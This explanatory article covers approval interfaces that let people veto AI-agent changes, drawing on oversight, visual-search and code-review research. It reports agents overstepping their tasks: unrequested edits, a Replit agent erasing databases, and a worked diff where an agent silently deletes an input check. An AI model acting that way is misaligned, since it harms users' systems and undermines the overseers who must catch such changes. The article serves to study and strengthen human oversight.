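# Designing review and approval interfaces so that people can veto AI-made changes

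## What a meaningful veto requires

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little human help. Agents write code, edit documents, run commands and operate web browsers. Most of these products still leave some decisions to a human. The software shows a person a change, or a description of one, and waits for them to approve or reject it. That person is the approver (or reviewer, when the change is code), and the screen where they decide is the approval interface.

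The approver is there to stop unwanted changes, meaning changes they would reject if they understood what the changes do. These include bugs, additions nobody requested, and actions that cause harm. People approve many such changes without understanding them. Designers can show every edited line or only a summary, ask for approval once or a hundred times, and label machine-written text. Experiments and records of real use are needed to find out which of these choices help people refuse the right changes. But a refusal can work only if certain conditions are met.

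### Where an approver can say no

An approver can review an agent's work at up to four points, and the earliest is the plan. Many agents write out their plan and let the person edit it before anything happens. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the authors' own company, and found that some put real effort into this stage. They questioned the agent about its design, split big jobs into small pieces and occasionally wrote the crucial code themselves to constrain the agent. Refusing a plan wastes almost no work. But a plan describes work that doesn't exist yet, and one developer complained that the agent sometimes goes off "on a tangent" anyway.

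Once work starts, the agent may stop to show a permission prompt, which is a request to allow one action, such as a command or a file edit. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a research tool whose agent operates a web browser and must get approval before any step it can't undo, such as paying for museum tickets. Refusing permission prevents the action, but each prompt covers only one action, and some harm becomes visible only in the combined effect of several.

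When the agent has finished, the approver usually gets a diff, which shows what the agent added, removed or altered. In shared software projects, the diff comes inside a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before it joins the main version. This is the first time the approver can see the change itself, and the developers in the interviews talked about this stage more than any other. One read and approved every line of serious work, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. An agent asked to fix one thing may make unnecessary edits elsewhere, so developers felt they had to reread the whole change after each round of revisions.

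The last chance to veto a change is to reverse it after it has been made. Version control makes it easy to restore old code, but it can't unsend an email, and Dhanorkar and colleagues point to cases where an agent from the coding company Replit erased databases. Somebody also has to notice the problem first, which may take months.

Between these points, a person can watch the agent's trace, its displayed record of steps and reasons, and interrupt. The interviewed developers rarely did this. One found that a redirected agent wouldn't get back on track, and so would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start over.

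Users have to notice a mistake before any of these controls can help. In the museum ticket example from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the user can edit the plan, take over the browser or refuse the payment, but only after spotting that the agent picked the wrong day.

### A small example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to retry an invoice request when the network fails. The agent returns the diff below, where minus signs mark removed lines and plus signs mark added lines.

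```diff
 def fetch_invoice(invoice_id):
-    if not invoice_id.isdigit():
-        raise ValueError("invalid invoice id")
-    response = http.get(f"{BASE_URL}/invoices/{invoice_id}", timeout=5)
-    return response.json()
+    for attempt in range(3):
+        try:
+            response = http.get(f"{BASE_URL}/invoices/{invoice_id}", timeout=5)
+            return response.json()
+        except ConnectionError:
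+            if attempt == 2:
+                raise
+            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
```

The retries are fine. The function now tries three times, waits one second and then two seconds between attempts, and passes the error on if the last attempt fails. But it no longer rejects invoice numbers that contain non-digit characters. A caller can now pass in `../customers/17`, and the request may fetch a customer record instead of an invoice.

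To catch this, the approver has to notice that two of the four lines marked with a minus sign never come back. The other two, the request and the return, reappear further down inside the loop, so the approver must match old lines against new ones to find what is missing. Then they have to recall that there was no mention of input checks in the task, which makes the deletion a case of overreach, an agent's action beyond what the user asked for.

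It is harder to tell whether the deletion matters, because that depends on files the diff doesn't show. The agent has only removed redundant code if every caller already checks the number, but it has opened a security hole if the number comes straight from a web address that anyone can type.

Nothing else on the screen draws attention to the problem. Unless the project has a test that gives the function a malformed number, every test passes. This makes it a silent defect, a fault that leaves all visible checks passing. The earlier approval points wouldn't have helped much. The plan probably read "wrap the request in a retry loop", which is a good plan, and a permission prompt that only names the file would have given the approver nothing to object to.

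### Five conditions

To stop an AI-made change, an approver must be able to see it and understand its effect, have enough time to do so, have the power to stop it, and be willing to use that power. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophy, law and psychology to reach a very similar list. It defines a person overseeing an AI system as effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

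Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to tell that a risk exists and which action would avert it. This requires both seeing and understanding, which are worth separating in interface design because they fail for different reasons. An approver may miss a deleted check because the file is collapsed, or may see the deletion in a fully expanded diff and still not know what code calls the affected function.

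Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that weakens the other conditions in the definition, rather than as a condition of its own. It mostly weakens epistemic access, but in extreme cases it also weakens causal power, since a person may not reach the button if the override is available only for a split second. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Their example is a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person can't help drifting off, and is therefore ineffective despite having all the controls and information.

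A reviewer has no power to veto a change through a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to influence the system, like a stop button that doesn't work. Software examples include a "reject" button that appears after the command has already run and a review comment on a pull request that merges automatically once the tests pass. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line or throwing away a day of an agent's work, still gives the reviewer the power to veto but makes them less willing to use it.

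A reviewer's willingness to veto a change is fragile. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must ensure that a system is fair and also invite the best candidates, but can only do the first by compromising the second. A developer who asked for the retries because a release is waiting faces a smaller version of this conflict. Accountability can also backfire, because people who must file a report each time they override the system may stop overriding it. An interface where approving takes one click and rejecting opens a mandatory comment box presumably discourages vetoes in the same way. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

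Sterz and colleagues offer a conceptual framework. They list sixteen factors that should help or hurt, from training to exhaustion, and use earlier research to infer which condition each one affects. They don't measure how much any factor matters, and they say that effectiveness comes in degrees and that how much is enough depends on the context. On their account, a person is morally responsible for averting a risk only if they have the power, knowledge and self-control to avert it. So if a company collects approvals from people who couldn't have understood the change, it has a record of approval, but those people aren't morally responsible for averting the change's risks.

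The conditions also fail one at a time. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when busy they might not even notice they were doing it. A third started by checking the system's work and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

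Several interviewees stayed active throughout, prompting, approving and asking for fixes, but they checked only whether the end result worked. This is still passive acceptance, because they approved changes without an examination that could have revealed a problem. One interviewee didn't go through much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". That person would miss the retry change every time, because it works.

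Some of this is sensible. The same people said they checked more carefully when the stakes were high, and nobody needs to audit a throwaway demo line by line. So the amount of checking alone is a poor measure of whether a veto works.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

A better measure uses three rates. The catch rate is the share of unwanted changes that the approver rejects or corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable changes that the approver rejects. The base rate is the share of all submitted changes that are unwanted.

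In a hypothetical set of 1,000 changes, 10 are unwanted (a base rate of 1%), and an approver catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted changes | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Acceptable changes | about 940 | about 50 | 990 |
| All changes | about 942 | about 58 | 1,000 |

This approver is fairly good and approves about 94% of the 1,000 changes. Someone with perfect judgment would approve 99%. An approver who rejected 58 changes at random without reading any would also approve about 94%, but would stop fewer than one of the ten unwanted changes on average. A high approval rate in a product's logs therefore doesn't by itself prove passive acceptance.

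The general relation, with *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, is:

approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

When the base rate of unwanted changes, *b*, is small, the catch rate, *c*, has little effect on the approval rate. At a base rate of 1%, an approver whose catch rate falls from 80% to zero, with the same false alarm rate, goes from approving about 94% of changes to about 95%. At a base rate of 30%, the same drop would raise the approval rate from about 73% to about 97%, which anyone looking at the logs would notice. Approval rates are therefore useful for judging vigilance only where unwanted changes are common and someone knows roughly how common. Measuring a catch rate directly requires knowing which changes were unwanted, so experimenters plant faults of their own (seeded defects) and count how many of them people find.

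However, an approver who sees results like those in the table day after day learns that objecting is usually a mistake and approving almost never is. Only 8 of the 58 rejections were right, about one in seven, and each of the others led to an argument or another round with the agent. Of the 942 approvals, 940 were right.

Reviewers could also become stricter. They might then catch 9 of the 10 bad changes but wrongly reject 15% of the acceptable ones, which means refusing about 99 more good changes to stop one more bad one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the bad change would have done, such as adding a typo to a help page or deleting a database. An interface that only makes people more suspicious therefore hasn't clearly improved anything. A better result is a higher catch rate at the same false alarm rate.

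### Why people miss what is rare

Research on visual search gives good reason to doubt the worked example's assumption that an approver's catch rate is fixed. In visual search experiments, people report whether a target is present among similar objects. They become far more likely to miss targets as targets become rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) credits a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues with first bringing this problem into research on visual cognition. Untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in a tenth of displays or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

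Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in that session.

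People may miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before saying "present" when "absent" is nearly always right. They may also give up the search sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically lowers both hits and false alarms, which fits both explanations. In eye-tracking studies, people often never look directly at a rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it as a distractor.

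The newest explanation for why people miss rare targets is that their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among L shapes over 1,420 displays, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. Accuracy fell when minds wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. When a target was present, statistical models that ignored mind wandering predicted accuracy far worse, but a model that ignored rarity predicted it just as well. The result surprised the researchers, and it relies on yes-or-no self-reports from people doing a dull task online, with targets ten times as common as the unwanted changes in the worked example, so it seems too early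 to drop the older explanations.

The accounts lead to different advice for an interface:

- If approvers never look at the bad line, then layout, ordering and highlighting should matter, because they decide where the eyes go. In the retry example, a display that separated lines the agent moved from lines it deleted would leave two lines to look at.
- If the criterion has shifted, better display won't be enough, and approvers need to meet unwanted changes more often. *Individual differences* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, among them forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and these raised false alarms too. The probe-trial study likewise reports a smaller effect when people get trials with known targets and feedback. For an approval interface, this would mean mixing in known bad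 changes and telling people afterwards whether they caught them. It also gives some reason to doubt an "approve" button that stays gray for five seconds.
- If minds wander, shorter sessions and fewer long runs of harmless changes should help.

The rare-target effect implies that as agents improve, approvers catch a smaller share of the remaining unwanted changes. Fewer unwanted changes can still get through overall. For example, an approver who stops 90 of 100 unwanted changes lets 10 through. If a better agent produces only 10 and the approver, now less attentive, stops 6, only 4 get through. However, those 4 may be subtler or more damaging than the faults the earlier agent made.

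These search tasks also differ from code review. Anyone who looks straight at a T among Ls can tell it is there, but an approver can look straight at the deleted input check and still not understand what it was for. Search experiments therefore provide evidence about the first of the five conditions, but much less about the second.

### Watching, habituation and deference

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) points out that a screening mammogram stays in view until the expert decides to move on. A diff does the same for its reviewer. Older research on vigilance used brief signals that disappeared whether or not anyone saw them, which is closer to watching an agent's trace scroll by.

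*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants, reports, citing vigilance studies going back to 1950, that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. If so, a live view of the agent's steps is a weak safeguard however well designed, and an interface works better if it stops the agent and asks the person a specific question. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seem to have reached a similar conclusion on their own. They ignored the trace and reacted to crude cues, such as an abnormally long run.

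Bainbridge also argues that someone who takes over when automation goes wrong needs more skill than the routine job demanded, as well as a current picture of what the system is doing. People build that understanding by doing the work and seeing what follows, and automation takes that experience away. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. If Bainbridge is right, an approver's catch rate can decline over months even if the interface doesn't change, and a test on fresh volunteers won't detect the decline.

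Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal, and experiments with security warnings have tested it directly. Unlike the rare-target effect, which depends on how few of the changes are bad, habituation needs only repetition. A reviewer pays less attention to the hundredth identical prompt than to the first, even if they still believe that some of the prompts are for dangerous changes. This suggests that prompts should be few and that those for risky actions should look different from those for routine ones.

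Cutting the number of prompts should help on both counts. If a rule allows 800 harmless actions out of 1,000 without a prompt, the approver sees 200 prompts that still include the same 10 unwanted actions, so the base rate of unwanted actions among the prompts rises from 1% to 5%. This only works if the 800 actions are in fact harmless.

Approvers may also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, they follow wrong advice. An approver in the retry example makes an omission error if they skip the diff because an AI reviewer reported no issues, and a commission error if they accept the deletion because the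 agent called the check redundant.

The bias affected experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. The review also covers complacency, a related drop in attention that occurs when people juggle several tasks and that simple practice doesn't fix. People who approve agents' work normally have other tasks competing for their attention. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 8 of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back later to review its work.

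If instructions don't prevent automation bias, a banner saying that AI makes mistakes will probably do very little. The European Union's AI Act nonetheless relies partly on awareness. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This duty begins on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and in August 2028 for another, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

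Changing the order of events looks more promising than a reminder. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people had to think about a case for a while before making a final decision. This partly countered the influence of the machine's answer, although people liked the system less. They also suggest withholding the machine's verdict until the person has formed their own. In code review, that would mean showing the diff before the agent's summary and the AI reviewer's findings. Most reviewers would probably find this annoying, and large diffs are often unreadable without the summary.

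## Code-review experiments on change size, order and checklists

Researchers measured how well people review code for decades before AI agents began writing it. In a typical experiment, developers review a small code change with a few defects planted in it, and a comment about a problem that doesn't exist counts as a false alarm. People wrote the code in these experiments, but reviewers saw it much as approvers of AI-made changes do today, as a list of files with a diff for each.

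### Limits on lines and speed

Advice about review load usually sets a maximum number of lines per review and per hour. Such limits go back to Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections at IBM in 1976. A trained moderator led a small group through the code in a meeting, using written checklists. According to *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book from the review-tool vendor SmartBear, Fagan tried many variations before settling on a procedure for up to 250 lines. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fagan credited inspections with finding most errors before testing began, and up to 80% in some cases. It also describes a later study in which people spotted most defects while preparing alone, and another that found no significant difference in detection with and without a meeting. So reviewing alone at a screen, as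 is common now, probably catches nearly as many defects as meeting would.

The limits on review size and speed that people quote today come mostly from a 2006 study that SmartBear ran with a development group at Cisco. For ten months, SmartBear's own review tool recorded how many lines people reviewed, how long they took and how many defects they logged. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, a first-person account of the study, recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, at under 500 lines an hour. The main evidence is that defect density, the number of defects logged per line, fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. Conley's blog post about the study, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, reports that when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, defect density was below average in 87% of cases. Conley was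 wary of the study because it read like a sales pitch for the tool.

Using defect density as the measure is a bigger problem than the sales interest. Nobody planted defects in the Cisco code, so nobody knew how many each change contained. A low density could mean that reviewers missed bugs or that there were few to find. Large changes often contain moved or generated code, which may well have fewer bugs per line.

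Defect density can also fall as changes get larger simply because it is divided by the number of lines. Suppose every review found exactly two defects. Density would be 20 per thousand lines for a 100-line change and 4 per thousand for a 500-line change, whether or not the larger change had more defects to find. Comparing density with review speed has the same flaw, because both are calculated from the number of lines, so a large review tends to look both fast and unproductive. The 87% figure is also less striking than it sounds. If many reviews log no defects and a few log a lot, well over half of all reviews will be below average at any speed. The AgileConnection article acknowledges that it presents conclusions without explaining the statistics or the experimental controls, and refers readers to the book.

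Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, offer better evidence on speed. They analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers following the Personal Software Process, in which people log their own time and defects and review their own work. After controlling for several other factors, they found that reviewing at 200 lines an hour or slower was effective, and that code reviews at that pace removed more than half of the defects. This is still a correlation. The developers also knew what they had meant to write, whereas someone approving another person's change has to work that out.

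The best experimental evidence on change size comes from *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019). In the experiment, 50 people, 46 of them professionals, reviewed three changes to a text editor. Reviewers saw 31 lines in the small change, which contained 3 defects, and 233 and 490 lines in the two large changes, which contained 10 and 9 defects. They caught 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones.

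Those averages compare different defects, so the researchers also tracked a single type, method calls with arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) caught it. Of the 25 people who reviewed the 490-line change next, 9 (36%) caught a defect of the same type there. Ten of those 25 had caught it only in the small change, and none caught it only in the large one. The results were similar for a second call with swapped arguments in the same large change, and for the people who reviewed that change last.

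Tiredness may have contributed to the drop, since everyone reviewed the small change first, but it probably wasn't the main cause. The drop was about as large for people who reached the 490-line change second as for those who reached it third. The experiment doesn't establish the main cause. The researchers found no clear sign that the drop was larger for reviewers with less working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it), as it should have been if reviewers were overloaded. People may put less effort into each line when there are more lines to review.

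Reviewers in this experiment chose their own pace, and total review time was the best predictor of how many defects they found. Each extra 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect found, out of 22 across the three changes. This is also a correlation, since diligent reviewers may both take longer and look harder.

| Limit or finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Up to 250 lines per inspection | Fagan's trials in industry |
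| 200 to 400 lines per review | Correlation in the Cisco records |
| Under 500 lines an hour | Correlation in the Cisco records |
| 200 lines an hour or slower | Correlation with statistical controls (Kemerer and Paulk) |
| Higher catch rate in a 31-line change than in a 490-line change | Experiment (Baum and colleagues) |

Experiments support the claim that smaller changes are easier to review, but none of these studies supports a specific cutoff, such as 400 lines rather than 300 or 600.

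At the recommended Cisco limit of 500 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change takes four hours to review, so two such changes a day would be a full-time job. At 200 lines an hour, one change takes ten hours. Reviewing 400 lines at a time divides the four hours into five manageable sittings of 48 minutes, but it doesn't reduce the total. A reviewer who finishes the change in half an hour is reading 4,000 lines an hour, eight times the recommended limit.

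A limit in lines per hour also treats all lines as equally hard to review. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers spent an average of about 24 minutes on the 490-line change and 27 minutes on the 233-line one, or roughly 1,230 and 520 lines an hour, yet they caught about 35% of the defects in each. The longer change was mostly moved code, while the shorter one altered a more complex algorithm. The similar detection rates may be a coincidence, since the defects differed too. Still, an interface that warns people when they exceed 500 lines an hour would have flagged the review of the longer change far more strongly, for no obvious gain. Counting only the lines that need judgment would make more sense, but somebody has to decide which lines those are.

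### File order

Most review tools list the files of a change alphabetically. Reviewers tend to start at the top, so file names have some influence on what they read. In a talk about code review, Bacchelli (2022) cites a study in which reviewers began with the first file shown in more than half of reviews.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects what reviewers catch. They gave 106 participants, 72 of whom described themselves as software developers, a Java change of five files, each between 44 and 63 lines long. The first and last files each contained one seeded defect. One was a corner-case error: a discount rule left out customers at level 2, contrary to the comment above the code. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made shipping costs to the UK wrong. The researchers renamed the files to swap the two defects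 for about half of the participants, and didn't tell anyone about the defects.

| Defect | Caught when its file came first | Caught when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The drop was statistically significant for the corner-case defect but not for the missing `break`. Position may still matter for defects like the missing `break`, because the sample was too small to reliably distinguish a nine-point drop from none. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. When asked afterwards, nearly three-quarters said that position hadn't affected whether they found the corner-case defect.

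Fregnan and colleagues report 64% lower odds of catching the corner-case defect, which later papers sometimes repeat as a 64% lower likelihood. Odds are the number of people who caught the defect divided by the number who missed it. The share of people who caught it fell by 25 percentage points, or about two-fifths.

Records from real projects support the same conclusion, but more weakly. The same researchers analyzed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines and for test files, which often come late in the alphabet. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for a link between file position and latent bugs in 330,343 pull requests, counting a file as having a latent bug if a later bug fix involved it. The share of such files rose from 56.7% in first position to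 61.5% in thirtieth, a small difference over a long list. The measure is also loose, as the high starting figure suggests.

In the same records, reviewers gave each file less attention as pull requests grew. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. But files with more comments weren't less likely to need a bug fix later. A reviewer can comment on a file without catching what is wrong with it, and reviewers may comment most on the files that are hardest to get right.

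Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bugs, while very small and very large ones had higher rates. This does not fully fit the advice to keep changes small. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a tiny change may give reviewers too little context. It could also be that developers make tiny changes to fragile files that would need fixing again anyway, and the records can't distinguish between these explanations.

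It is less clear what should replace alphabetical file order. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), only 10.2% of 1,355 surveyed developers considered alphabetical order optimal. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) reports that comments didn't follow alphabetical order in 44.6% of more than 23,000 pull requests, and that reviewers often began with the largest diff, the files closest to the description, or the tests.

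Baum and colleagues tried to derive a better order from theory. They proposed grouping related pieces of code together and giving reviewers information before they need it, so that reviewers have less to hold in memory. They compared orders that followed these principles with orders that broke them as badly as possible. Among the 18 people who saw a good and a bad order that both kept each file intact, the median reviewer found 8.7 defects an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the orders could also mix pieces from different files, the median was again higher with the good order, but the mean was slightly higher with the bad one. The researchers had planned for at least 60 participants and got 50, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

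Reviewers with more working memory did catch somewhat more delocalized defects, which a person can find only (or much more easily) by combining information from several places in the code. For other defects, the correlation was practically zero. The deleted input check in the previous section's retry example is a delocalized defect, because whether it matters depends on the code that calls the function. An interface that showed those callers next to the deletion would spare the approver from having to remember them. That seems a more promising use of the theory than reordering the file list, although the experiment didn't test it.

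Moving one file to the top pushes others down. In the Fregnan experiment, reviewers found whichever defect came last less often, so reordering helps only if the tool can predict which files are most likely to contain a problem. A tool that predicts badly could be worse than alphabetical order, which at least doesn't systematically put risky files last.

### Splitting mixed changes

Developers often put unrelated edits into one change, such as a bug fix together with some renaming. Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, inspected 453 changes from four open-source projects and found that 17% addressed more than one issue. They then wrote a program to separate the issues automatically. It treats two changed lines as related if any of these conditions holds:

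- Both lines changed only in formatting.
- One line depends on the other, for instance because it uses a value that the other sets.
- The lines changed in a similar way, such as five `return` statements that all gained the same `.clone()` call.

The program then links every pair of related lines. Lines linked directly or through other lines form a group, and each group becomes a separate slice for the reviewer. In 54 of the 78 mixed changes (69%), the slices exactly matched the split that three people had agreed on.

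One of Tao and Kim's examples shows how this could help with a silent defect. A developer working on Ant, a tool for building software, renamed a parameter from `force` to `forceOverwrite` but forgot to update the line that used it, so the setting no longer took effect. The developer found the mistake soon afterwards and noted that no test seemed to catch it. The slicing program put these lines in their own slice, separate from the change covered by the description. A reviewer who saw that slice alone would have been much more likely to spot the mistake, though Tao and Kim didn't measure this for that defect.

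Tao and Kim tested whether splitting mixed changes helps people understand them. They had 18 computer science students answer questions about twelve mixed changes, half split and half not. Students scored 9.40 on average with the split changes and 7.94 with the originals, a significant difference, but took slightly longer with the split changes, about 41 minutes against 36. However, Tao and Kim used only changes that their program had split correctly, and most of the questions were about what a change did rather than what was wrong with it.

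di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked the question that matters more for a veto, which is whether splitting helps people catch defects. They gave 28 people (12 professional developers and 16 students) about 100 lines of changes to a small arcade game, with three seeded defects. Half received a single pull request that mixed a new feature with a reorganization of existing code. The other half received the same edits as two pull requests.

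| | One mixed change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects caught (of 42 possible in each group) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Splitting didn't raise the catch rate, which was slightly lower for split changes. The only statistically significant result in the table was a fall in false alarms. That would be useful, since false alarms discourage people from objecting, but the result is based on seven comments in total, and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. A hundred lines may also be too few for splitting to make much difference. Neither experiment included a mixed change of a thousand lines, where splitting would presumably help most.

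Automatic splitting also has trouble with cases like the retry example. The old function made the network request only if the input check passed, so a program that follows dependencies would probably link the deleted check to the request and put everything in one slice. A person or a language model has to recognize that adding retries and removing a check are separate decisions.

*D-Diff* (Muto, Ueno and Hayashi, 2026) presents a tool for making that kind of correction by hand. It works on two consecutive commits, which are saved sets of edits in version control. The tool shows three versions of a file side by side: the original, the version after the first commit and the version after the second. Each commit is the difference between two neighboring columns. When the developer edits the middle version, or clicks a button to copy a line into it from either side, a change moves from one commit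 to the other while the final code on the right stays the same.

For the retry example, the developer would put the input check back into the middle version. The first commit would then only add retries, and the second would look like this:

```diff
 def fetch_invoice(invoice_id):
-    if not invoice_id.isdigit():
-        raise ValueError("invalid invoice id")
     for attempt in range(3):
         try:
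```

The deletion is now a change of its own, so the approver can find it without matching old lines to new ones, and can accept the retries while refusing the rest.

In a test with eight students, the median time to correct a boundary between two commits fell from 530 seconds with a standard code editor to 230 seconds with D-Diff. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. The test probably favored D-Diff, since the researchers created most of the errors by moving whole lines, which its buttons undo. The students did worst when one line contained edits that belonged to both commits, partly because they didn't notice the overlap. Muto and colleagues didn't test whether anyone caught more defects. D-Diff makes it easier to split a change, but someone must already suspect that the change needs splitting, and for now the tool handles only two commits that touch the same file.

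### Checklists, instructions and earlier comments

The studies above changed what reviewers saw. Other researchers have left the code unchanged and told people how to review it. Checklists were part of Fagan's inspection method from the beginning. They seem an obvious fit for an approval interface, which could show a few questions beside the diff.

Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, compared participants who reviewed as they liked, participants with a checklist, and participants with a guided checklist that led them through the code step by step. The guided checklist helped more with a simple change and the ordinary checklist with a complex one, but the researchers found no strong overall relationship between guidance and performance. This is a disappointing result for checklists, because most participants had little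 or no experience of code review, and beginners might be expected to benefit most from being told what to do.

Earlier attempts to teach people a better way of reading code also had mixed results. Baum and colleagues describe a technique from the early 2000s, designed to find delocalized defects, that had no significant effect on the catch rate. A later experiment found that it made reviewers more efficient. In eye-tracking studies summarized by di Biase and colleagues, people who read through all of the code before examining any details found the defect faster. The researchers didn't assign this way of reading, though, so it may just be more common among better reviewers.

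In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants review code that contained a vulnerability. A brief instruction to focus on security raised their chances of finding it about eightfold. Adding a security checklist didn't significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers tailored it to the change and its vulnerability. Apparently many reviewers could recognize the problem but didn't look for it unless asked.

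This is encouraging for interface design because a single sentence is easy to add. A tool that noticed the deleted `isdigit` check could ask the approver to consider what input the function now accepts. But participants saw the instruction only once, in an experiment. If it appeared above every diff, approvers would probably get used to it within weeks and respond to it less, so it seems better to reserve it for changes that touch something sensitive. People looking hard for security problems might also raise more false alarms or overlook ordinary bugs.

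That kind of trade-off did appear when researchers told people to read the tests first. Tests describe what the code should do, so reading them first could help a reviewer understand the main code. But developers tend to see tests as less important, as Bacchelli notes, and alphabetical order often puts them last. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini et al., 2019), an experiment with 93 developers, found that people who read the tests first caught more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the main code, but reported fewer maintainability problems in the main code. As with file order, people seem to give more attention to whatever they read first, at the expense of the rest.

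Earlier reviewers' comments, which most tools show immediately, may not narrow what the next reviewer looks for. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested this with 85 developers. Those who saw a comment about a type of bug that reviewers don't usually consider were more likely to find another instance of it, and no less likely to find other types. A comment about a common type of bug made no difference, presumably because people were already checking for it.

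This suggests that hiding a colleague's comments from the approver of an important change until the end of the review has little benefit. However, those comments were correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an earlier reviewer is wrong or writes "looks good to me" under a change with a serious defect. Automation bias involves that kind of misplaced reassurance, so applying the result to an AI reviewer's comments would require a separate test.

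### From human authors to agents

Reviewers of human-written code can ask the author why a line disappeared, and they often know how careful that author is. An AI agent will usually answer questions about its code too, but there may be nobody who can vouch for the answers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they relied less on the author's track record when they thought an AI had written the change. Unclear ownership was also a more common reason to pause the review (29.3% for AI-written changes, 14.6% for human-written ones).

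Participants in the study by Baum and colleagues couldn't talk to the code's author or to other reviewers, and had never worked on the project. In these respects, the experiments resemble the review of AI-written code more than ordinary code review, so the participants' catch rates may be a better guide to approving an agent's work than to reviewing a colleague's.

Other differences probably make the experimental catch rates higher than those in real reviews. The small change in that study had three defects in 31 lines, and one participant said they were "rarely exposed to code that bad." Real changes contain far fewer defects, and people miss a larger share of rare targets. The seeded defects were also mostly ordinary slips, such as swapped arguments or a forgotten condition. None of the three experiments that measured catch rates for size, order or splitting included a case of overreach.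 To catch overreach, a reviewer has to compare the change with the request, and searching the code for errors may not reveal it.

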